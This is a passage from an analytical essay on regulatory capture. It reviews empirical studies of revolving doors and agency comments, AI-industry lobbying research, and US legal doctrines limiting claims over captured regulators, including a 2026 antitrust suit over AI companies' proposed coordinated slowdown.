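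Now suppose the agency's first draft exempted small models that pose little danger, and the large company persuaded it to remove the exemption. Policy has moved away from the public interest and towards the company's. If internal emails show that the company knew the small models were safe and wanted to burden its rivals, they are also evidence of intent. Several lost exemptions would make a good case for capture, though one is not yet a pattern. It would probably be weak capture, since the tests could still prevent more harm than the distorted rule caused. The remedy would be to restore the exemptions and keep the tests.

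In a close parallel, Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco, and Congress later gave the agency that power. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar treats the FDA's long effort to regulate tobacco as a victory over industry pressure. Wallach replies that Philip Morris may well have wanted rules that would keep out new competitors. Both could be right, because the same law can protect smokers and also protect the largest cigarette company from competition.

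Sam Altman's request for an agency to license powerful AI systems raises the same difficulty. His support is not evidence that licensing would be bad for the public or that OpenAI's motives were pure. The details of the licensing rules, and who asked for them, would be much more informative.

### Capture without a plan

Requiring proof of intent may exclude some of the most effective kinds of industry influence. In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, alleging that its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, that classification meant the fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled against Smiley.

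In one case Kwak discusses, a regulator helped a company defeat a lawsuit, but he doesn't think this proves capture. Sparing banks from fifty different sets of rules might have made credit cheaper, and the regulator might have thought this was the correct reading of the law. He suggests that officials can come to share an industry's outlook without any bribe or promise of a job, which he calls cultural capture. They are more likely to accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles.

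Psychologists and economists have found such effects in experiments. People favour members of their own group even when the groups are formed at random, and trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another experiment, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. These studies make cultural capture believable, but their subjects were not regulators making policy. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

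Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, cultural capture counts only if it harms the public and companies deliberately shape how officials think. This excludes an official who picks up the industry's views from old classmates. In practice, it also excludes a company that plans its influence carefully but writes nothing down. DuPont's lawyer ran workshops on keeping such plans out of writing.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, but believe that false accusations are currently far more common. They give no figures for either. Wallach lends them some support by arguing that the idea of cultural capture lets critics of an industry dismiss anyone who disagrees as an unconscious victim of its influence, without having to show that the policy is bad. Kwak, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), "completely" concedes that the effect is hard to prove, because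 every regulatory decision has several possible causes. He still thinks it would be foolish to guard only against bribery and ignore the other ways of winning officials over.

Shapiro would presume capture if an agency consistently adopts the policies that companies favour, and would put the burden on the agency to defend its choices. Most safety statutes tell an agency to protect people as far as is reasonable, while companies usually want less regulation. This test would catch companies that are careful to hide their influence, since it doesn't depend on finding their emails. It would also put Carpenter's honest drug regulator under suspicion, though the regulator could respond by explaining what it had learned about each company.

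How much evidence of capture is needed depends on what it will be used to justify. Abolishing an agency or accusing its staff of serving an industry requires something close to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Shapiro's presumption seems enough for an investigation. Keeping lawsuits available as a second safeguard requires even less evidence, because an agency can also fail through error or lack of money.

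### A capture index and inspectors general

Carpenter thinks officials would better resist industry pressure if someone regularly checked for it. In his ProMarket essay, he calls for an agreed "index" of capture and a presidential order setting out the criteria. Agencies already respond when reviewers judge their decisions by other criteria, such as fair procedure or costs and benefits.

It is hard to decide what an index of regulatory capture should count. Carpenter told a panel described in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* that one good sign of an uncaptured agency would be that industry has no advantage when the agency invites comments on its rules. But companies may do well in that process because they have better information, and his own 2004 model gives a reason not to infer capture from such an advantage. Another panellist, the law professor Neomi Rao, doubted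 that anyone could describe an uncaptured agency, because the public interest is so hard to identify. An index would also need to define what its score means. Carpenter's essay calls capture strong when the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy, whereas his book with Moss calls it strong when the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. An index could record warning signs, such as staff moving to the industry or repeated departures from a statute, but it would be better used to decide where to investigate than to conclude that an agency has been captured.

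Somebody would then have to investigate, and courts are poorly placed to do it because they usually judge whether a decision was lawful and seldom why an agency made it. In 2011 Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, proposed a new office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget to investigate and report on capture throughout the government (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2011). He has also suggested giving the task to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Carpenter likes this idea because inspectors general have the power to trace an industry's influence, but he worries that they are already too busy, and he told the panel that he would like some to work only on capture. Wallach is more sceptical, and would rather Whitehouse criticised bad policies on their merits.

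Inspectors general also depend on the cooperation of the people they investigate. In 2019 the EPA's acting inspector general was examining how the government had handled a rollback of pollution rules for some trucks. According to Government Executive's *Ex-Regulatory Chief Disturbed by Trump Team’s Failure to Cooperate With Watchdogs* (2019), he complained that OMB's regulatory review office had not answered his questions, and he rejected OMB's argument that the material was part of its private deliberations. OMB would have been an awkward place for Whitehouse's capture office, because OMB helps shape the rules the office would have examined. A 2025 bill, U.S. Congress' *Office of Management and Budget Inspector General Act*, would give OMB its own inspector general. Another 2025 bill would move the coordination of all inspectors general into OMB. In *Don’t Put Independent Watchdog Office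 Under White House Control*, the campaign group POGO opposes this move as a threat to their independence.

Government files can show whom an official met and what she changed afterwards, but proof of what a company intended is more likely to be in the company's own records. It took a private lawsuit to bring out DuPont's records.

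## What studies of capture have measured in different industries

Company files like DuPont's seldom become public, so researchers have to estimate how common capture is from things they can count, such as patents, fines, bank ratings and letters to agencies. For decades, few researchers did this work. Carpenter and Moss quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote in 1974 that research on capture "has not been systematic", and the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who still called the evidence "scarce" in 2006.

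Newer studies are more careful, but each measures only part of capture. Some test whether officials favour certain companies, some whether companies get the rules they ask for, and some only whether companies try to influence policy. Something other than capture could usually explain the results.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. It gives officials a motive to be lenient with a company that might later hire them. DuPont hired former EPA officials, but it is hard to tell what difference that made. To measure the effect of such moves, a researcher needs thousands of similar decisions made by officials whose later jobs are on record.

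The US Patent and Trademark Office has such records. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to any firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate.

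The difference was still about 8.5 points in the study's strictest comparison, which accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications than others. Examiners also had little chance to choose easy applications from a favoured firm, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each specialised unit.

Several further results count against the explanation that examiners approved more of a firm's patents, and later applied for a job there, because they admired its work. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. Those who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, but those who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their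 future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, although they should have received more if the firms' work had been better.

These results are strong evidence that the prospect of a job influenced decisions, but they don't show that there was an explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. The results also don't show that firms asked for leniency, which matters because capture requires some effort by the industry.

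The total effect may also have been small. Examiners who later joined the profession decided only 7% of the applications. Even if their future employers had filed all of these, a grant rate 12 percentage points higher on them would have raised the office's overall rate by less than one point. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend banning such moves, because a ban could discourage talented people from joining the office and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

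### Lawyers at the securities regulator

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The study traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

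The study measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive. Counting victories would not have worked, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can reflect either a strong case or a timid lawyer.

In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained more than their colleagues did. The differences were clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had obtained 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm with a typical amount of it, and were about 7% more likely to have sought criminal proceedings or charged the chief executive. deHaan and his co-authors think SEC lawyers pursue cases aggressively partly to develop and display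 the expertise that defence firms want.

A record of toughness could still conceal favours. An SEC lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might never have brought a case against its client, and the SEC does not release data on investigations that end without charges. deHaan and his co-authors looked for indirect signs of such favours in cases that attracted heavy press coverage, which the SEC could not easily have dropped. Lawyers who wanted to do favours in those cases would have had to bring milder charges, but the outcomes were no different.

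A study that cast doubt on whether the revolving door hurts SEC enforcement did find some weaker enforcement among SEC lawyers who were heading for specialist defence firms and worked in Washington, close to senior officials. It found the same among lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Michael Smallberg of POGO accepted the overall findings, but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that no single study could track every effect of the revolving door. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

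The patent and SEC studies conflict less than they appear to. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated the particular firms that later hired them, while deHaan and his co-authors mainly measured how tough lawyers were across all their cases. Suppose a lawyer handles 20 cases of equal size and collects 30% more than usual in 19 of them, but half the usual amount in the one involving her future employer. Her average is still 26% above normal.

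Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise research on credit rating agencies that found a similar mixture of skill and favouritism. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but in one study these analysts were also more accurate overall.

Future employers may also value different behaviour in the two jobs. A law firm that files patent applications gains little from an examiner who refuses them, while a firm that defends companies against the SEC may want to hire the lawyer who has just beaten it. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, the effect of the revolving door depends on what the next employer values.

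### Bank supervisors who take turns

American banking law created an unusually good test of whether supervisors apply the same rules in the same way. Many banks have state charters, and since the 1990s state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each supervisor rates the bank on matters such as its capital, loans and management. A fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, so the banks should be in no worse health when federal supervisors examine them than when state supervisors do.

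*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for management ratings, which leave the most room for judgement. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

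States whose bank supervisors were more lenient than federal supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid after the financial crisis. A bank with a wider gap between its state and federal ratings was also more likely to fail later.

It is less clear why state supervisors were lenient, and the researchers changed their explanation. In the January 2012 abstract, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013 they attributed the leniency to concern for the local economy and a lack of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the revolving door as a form of corruption. The measured gap between state and federal supervisors was about the same in both versions.

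Local unemployment explained more of the supervisors' leniency toward banks than any other factor. A supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs may be serving the public as he sees it, or he may have accepted the bank's own account of what the town needs, which would be closer to capture. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Whose comments change the rules

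Capture can also affect the rules themselves. Agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can compare what each group requested with what the agency did.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses had an important influence on the final rules, which grew as their share of the comments rose, but that other commenters did not. Earlier studies had found little sign of such influence, but later work has added support. *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015) describes studies that found "a high degree of bias" towards regulated companies in the comment process.

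*Comments That Count* (2026) found a similar advantage in the SEC's rules on how companies govern themselves. The SEC was more likely to cite letters from listed companies and to make changes that those companies wanted, particularly changes that favoured managers. The companies that wrote in also tended to have weaker governance, which is a reason to doubt that their advice was disinterested.

But companies may succeed with regulators because they have better information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. So an agency that weighed every comment fairly might still side with companies more often.

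Counting how often an agency cites a comment can also be misleading. Tran and her co-authors describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment to reject it, especially if it came from a well-resourced group, apparently to protect the rule from a legal challenge. *Comments That Count* reduces this problem by measuring changes to the rules as well as citations.

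### Evidence in comments on AI rules

If companies' influence comes from having better information, their comments on AI should contain a lot of evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting so much technical information that officials may be unable to check it all and other groups may be unable to answer it.

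Tran and her co-authors looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from federal agencies. They used AI models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and then compared comments of equal length. Their estimates imply the following numbers for a comment of typical length:

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
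| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

In public comments, businesses supplied less evidence than every other group except individuals. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and her co-authors found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

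This is useful evidence against the simplest version of that idea, but counting citations leaves out some of what companies tell officials. A company can describe its own tests without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for that information. The study also left out reports that commenters attached to their letters. Because it compared comments of equal length, it did not measure whether companies overwhelm officials by writing longer ones, which is part of what Wagner meant.

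The study also counted trade associations separately, although they typically represent industry. The associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and her co-authors suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

A small group of 38 organisations, out of 779 commenters, also accounted for 55% of the cases in which a commenter cited its own material. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. If such citations narrow what officials read, the problem lies with particular organisations more than with industry as a whole.

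Tran and her co-authors measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not whether agencies followed their advice, so their results don't contradict Yackee and Yackee's finding. Many of the AI proposals had not yet led to a final rule that could be examined. If companies turn out to influence AI rules while citing less evidence than their critics, their influence probably comes from something other than the sources they cite. Officials might trust the companies' expertise, worry about a rule's economic effects, or have heard from the companies in private.

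### Influence outside the public record

Companies can try to influence a rule before the public knows about it. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2014) examines private conversations between lobbyists and officials before an agency publishes a proposal. Lobbyists may use these conversations to shape the proposal or to keep a subject off the agency's agenda. If they block a rule, researchers will have no public comments to study.

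Companies can lobby again if OMB, the White House budget office, reviews an agency's rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that OMB reviewed. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because public interest groups lobbied without opposition in only a handful of cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). Companies might also lobby most on rules that OMB was already inclined to change. Haeder and Yackee think this is less likely because the president's staff have many chances to influence a draft before it reaches this review. But some changes may have corrected real mistakes.

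AI companies have plenty of private access to officials. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. It also notes that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so a company's public comment may be a poor guide to what its lobbyists request. The 85% figure measures only access, and nobody has linked it to changes in particular rules.

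### Interviews and news reports about AI

Wei and his co-authors studied how the industry was trying to influence American AI policy at an early stage. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

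| Form of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using the status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They were mainly concerned that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Stigler's main concern, that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors, came up in only three interviews.

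Wei and his co-authors use "information capture" more broadly than Wagner does, to include setting the agenda and withholding information as well as submitting too much of it. Only one expert described officials receiving too much information, which fits the later finding that businesses did not fill their comments with sources.

The interview counts show which methods worried experts, but not how well those methods worked. The researchers gave the experts a list of possible methods and asked which were most relevant, so the list may have prompted some answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they could disagree about whether a given policy was captured.

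In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports to study capture. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, disregard for existing law, sponsorship of events and exaggerated claims about technology, then found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Opinions that justified the industry's position were also common, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

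The study does not measure how much capture occurs, as Birhane and her co-authors say. A company can use many of the mechanisms without changing any policy. It may exaggerate what its product can do without persuading any official, and if it argues for a narrow reading of a copyright law, it may be right. In a short summary of the paper, Birhane and her co-authors describe the 249 instances as "fitting capture patterns", which is more accurate than calling them cases of capture.

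The results also depended heavily on where the articles came from. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around major AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

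Deciding what counted as a mechanism was difficult too. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They resolved their disagreements by discussing them, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 of the 17 interviews in 2024, yet lobbying hardly appeared in the Reuters articles, probably because routine lobbying is seldom news. Counts based on news reports therefore tend to miss quiet or familiar influence, while those based on interviews depend on what experts happen to notice.

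### What became public after the Boeing crashes

Some of the best evidence about a regulator comes out only after a disaster, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down if one sensor gave a false reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

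Investigators then obtained internal messages and documents. In 2020, a U.S. House committee reported that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Before the 737 MAX crashes, a researcher who counted approvals or job moves between the FAA and industry would probably have had no reason to single out the plane. Even the later evidence does not settle whether Boeing had captured the FAA. Managers who overrule their experts to please a company look captured, but officials deceived by a company may just lack the facts. Letting Boeing check its own work also looks suspicious, but Congress had encouraged the practice, and the FAA had too few engineers to do all the checking itself.

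Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and his co-authors cite a congressional investigation that largely blamed the collapse on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from the bank's two federal regulators, but its findings were published in 2011, too late to save the bank.

Investigations of disasters are also a poor measure of how often regulators fail. Suppose an agency approves 100 products and oversees 20 of them badly. If 5% of the badly overseen products and 1% of the others cause a disaster, each group will produce about one disaster on average. Investigators who examine only the disasters will miss 19 of the 20 badly overseen products, and nearly half of the disasters they examine will involve products that the agency oversaw properly.

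### Why results from one industry may not apply to another

A warning sign of capture in one industry, such as a high approval rate or frequent job moves between agencies and companies, may not be a reliable way to judge regulators in another. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), researchers' views on whether the revolving door is desirable vary with the agency they study.

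Capture is hard to measure partly because normal behaviour differs between agencies. The patent office granted 63% of the applications in Tabakovic and Wollmann's data, and nearly any application can succeed if the applicant narrows its claims enough. The SEC settled 93% of the cases that deHaan and his co-authors studied. If an agency that licensed AI models approved 90% of them, it might be lax, or companies might have withdrawn their weakest applications before it reached a decision. Only a comparison with similar decisions could help to show which explanation was right.

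Agencies also differ in the records they keep. Each letter from the patent office names both the examiner and the firm that filed the application. Court files name the SEC lawyers who bring civil cases, but the cases the SEC handles internally have no such files. For AI, the important decision may be an unrecorded choice not to write a rule, which would leave researchers with nothing comparable to count.

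Officials' job markets also differ between industries. Many law firms across the United States hire patent examiners, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how an examiner treated his future employer with how he treated firms that had no prospect of hiring him. Officials who oversee advanced AI might have only a few likely employers in the industry. If they were lenient towards all of them, researchers would have no company left for comparison. Some of the experts Wei and his co-authors interviewed did not yet see the revolving door as a major problem in AI. Another expected it to grow, perhaps to the scale seen in the defence industry, once rules were in force and companies needed people who understood them.

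Some harms are much easier to see than others. A bank failure has a date and a cost, so researchers can check whether lenient supervision came before it. Weak patents tend to attract fewer citations, which researchers can count. But if the victims don't notice the harm, as with PFOA or a faulty hiring algorithm, researchers will find little of it, however badly the regulator has performed.

The most convincing studies compare decisions within one system rather than across industries, such as how the same examiner treated different firms or how two supervisors rated the same bank. A new AI agency could make such research possible by assigning its reviewers at random, recording who decided each case and tracking where the reviewers later worked.

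Even then, the agency might make too few decisions for a statistical test. Suppose it approved 63% of models from most companies but 73% from companies that later hired its reviewers. By the usual standards, researchers would need about 340 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency that judged 20 models a year would take 34 years to make that many, even if they were split evenly between the groups. To get an answer sooner, researchers would have to examine individual case files.

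## Why capture itself seldom gives anyone a legal claim

Suppose the heater companies persuade the agency to drop its shut-off test, and their emails and the agency's files prove it beyond doubt. If no house has burned down yet, the people who live beside the heaters would have almost nobody to sue under American law.

Legal liability responds to harm, and tort law does not treat influence over a regulator as a harm in itself. If a company persuades an agency to relax a safety rule and a fire follows, a neighbour can sue over the fire, but she can recover the same damages whether or not the company influenced the agency. A separate negligence claim over the lobbying would probably fail, because a company owes the public no general duty to argue for strict rules and its lobbying led to the fire only through a decision that officials made for themselves. She would need some other law to sue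 the company for requesting the change, the agency for agreeing to it or the official for signing it.

### Why companies may lobby for rules that hurt others

In the 1950s a group of railways hired a public relations firm to turn people in Pennsylvania against trucks. The firm arranged articles and speeches that seemed to come from independent citizens, and the campaign helped persuade the governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railways, holding that the Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if the aim is to ruin a competitor and the campaign deceives the public. Governments need to hear what people want, and the First Amendment protects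 the right to petition them.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had allegedly pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay. The Court later extended the rule, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to cover petitions to agencies and courts. The doctrine began as a limit on antitrust law, but lower courts have applied it to many other civil claims because it rests partly on the right to petition.

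*City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) resembled a lawsuit over capture. One company controlled about 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, and its owners were friends of the mayor and other city leaders. After Omni began competing with it, the city restricted new billboards. A jury found that the company and the city had conspired against Omni, but the Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim. It refused to make an exception to the city's antitrust immunity for cases where officials conspire with a company, because officials often do what some group of citizens asks, and usually should. The Court added that the Sherman Act exists to protect competition, not to ensure good government.

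The doctrine has a "sham" exception, which removes protection when a company uses a government procedure itself to harm a competitor and does not care about the result. For example, a company might file groundless objections to a rival's licence application just to delay it. For lawsuits, the Court requires proof both that the case was objectively baseless and that the company brought it to interfere with a competitor through the litigation process itself. A company that captures a regulator usually wants the result it lobbies for, so its lobbying is not a sham.

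Companies have less protection when they capture a private body. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, writes an electrical safety code that many states adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued and won $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The case matters for AI if private groups write its safety standards. But the company that sued was a competitor that had lost sales, and someone hurt by a weak standard would have a harder time bringing an antitrust claim.

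Lying to a regulator can be a crime, as it was when Boeing's pilots misled the FAA, but victims may still have no claim of their own. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consultant had deceived the FDA to win clearance for bone screws that injured them. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced this claim because the FDA has powers to punish fraud against it. That reasoning is least reassuring when the agency is captured and unwilling to use those powers.

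### The chatbot subscribers' lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows how these rules might apply to AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

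The complaint also relies on a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint cites the statement's phrase "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier.

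No ruling had appeared in the news by early December 2026, and reports of the filing do not mention the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The plaintiffs still seem to have allowed for it. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They also accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object only to an agreement among the companies.

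The doctrine would probably protect the requests to government, but not a private agreement to slow down. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court found this illegal even though the lawyers wanted a new law, because the boycott itself had restrained trade before the government acted. The AI plaintiffs' greater difficulty may be proving that there was an agreement, since several executives publicly endorsing an essay is weak evidence of one. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation, but he was talking about starting work to give the public confidence in safety. In *Pennington*, the Court said that judges may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, so the July statement could still help the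 plaintiffs.

If the companies did agree to slow down, good motives might not protect them from liability. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the justification. Even under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, would also help prove that an agreement existed. Felstead notes that companies would not be conspiring if they stopped because a law required it.

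Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to ask the government for what they cannot safely arrange among themselves. This is welcome if they want a sensible pause. But companies that could not lawfully agree to shut out start-ups can lawfully ask Congress to require licences that only large companies could afford.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee reported in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both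 more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even if these critics were right about the companies' motives, a start-up would have no antitrust claim over the requests.

It can still oppose them politically, and it would have allies. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for cooperation on AI safety, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

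### Suing the regulator

The neighbour might prefer to sue the agency that dropped the shut-off test. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives consent for many injuries caused by careless federal employees, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Courts apply this exclusion when the official had a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. Decisions about how strictly to regulate an industry usually meet both conditions.

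Two Supreme Court cases show when people can sue the federal government over poor safety oversight. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline and victims' families argued that American officials had certified the plane without checking whether its waste bin met fire safety rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Court held that the government was immune because relying on manufacturers and making only spot checks was a policy choice about how to use limited staff. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required them to have. The Court allowed the case to proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific legal duty.

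The neighbour's prospects therefore depend on how Congress wrote the statute. If the statute required the agency to see a passing shut-off test before approving an app, she might have a claim when officials approved an app without one. If it told the agency to set "reasonable" standards, the decision to drop the test would almost certainly be immune. An industry that persuades Congress to write a vague statute makes its regulator harder to sue as well as easier to influence.

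Instead of seeking money, she could ask a court to order the agency to act. The main obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Like a prosecutor, an agency has to choose which violations are worth its time, and it does not use its power to coerce anyone when it declines to act.

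The presumption gives way if a statute tells the agency when it must enforce, and the Court left open whether it applies when an agency openly adopts a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its duties. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, thought courts could also step in if an official had declined to enforce in return for a bribe. But an industry can benefit just as much from less frequent inspections and quietly closed complaints as from an open refusal to enforce the law, and courts are least likely to review those quieter decisions. This gap is especially important if Engstrom is right that capture is a greater worry in individual enforcement decisions than in rulemaking.

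Some other countries, such as France, let victims claim compensation from the state when a regulator fails. Patients harmed by Mediator, a diabetes drug also prescribed for weight loss, were able to do so. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2016 that the medicines regulator had been at fault for leaving the drug on the market after July 1999, by which time it had enough warning of the danger. In 2021 a criminal court also fined the regulator €303,000. But victims still have to suffer harm first, and they must prove that the regulator was at fault even if it had been captured. Taxpayers also bear the cost, so liability may do little to deter individual officials.

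### What bribery law leaves out

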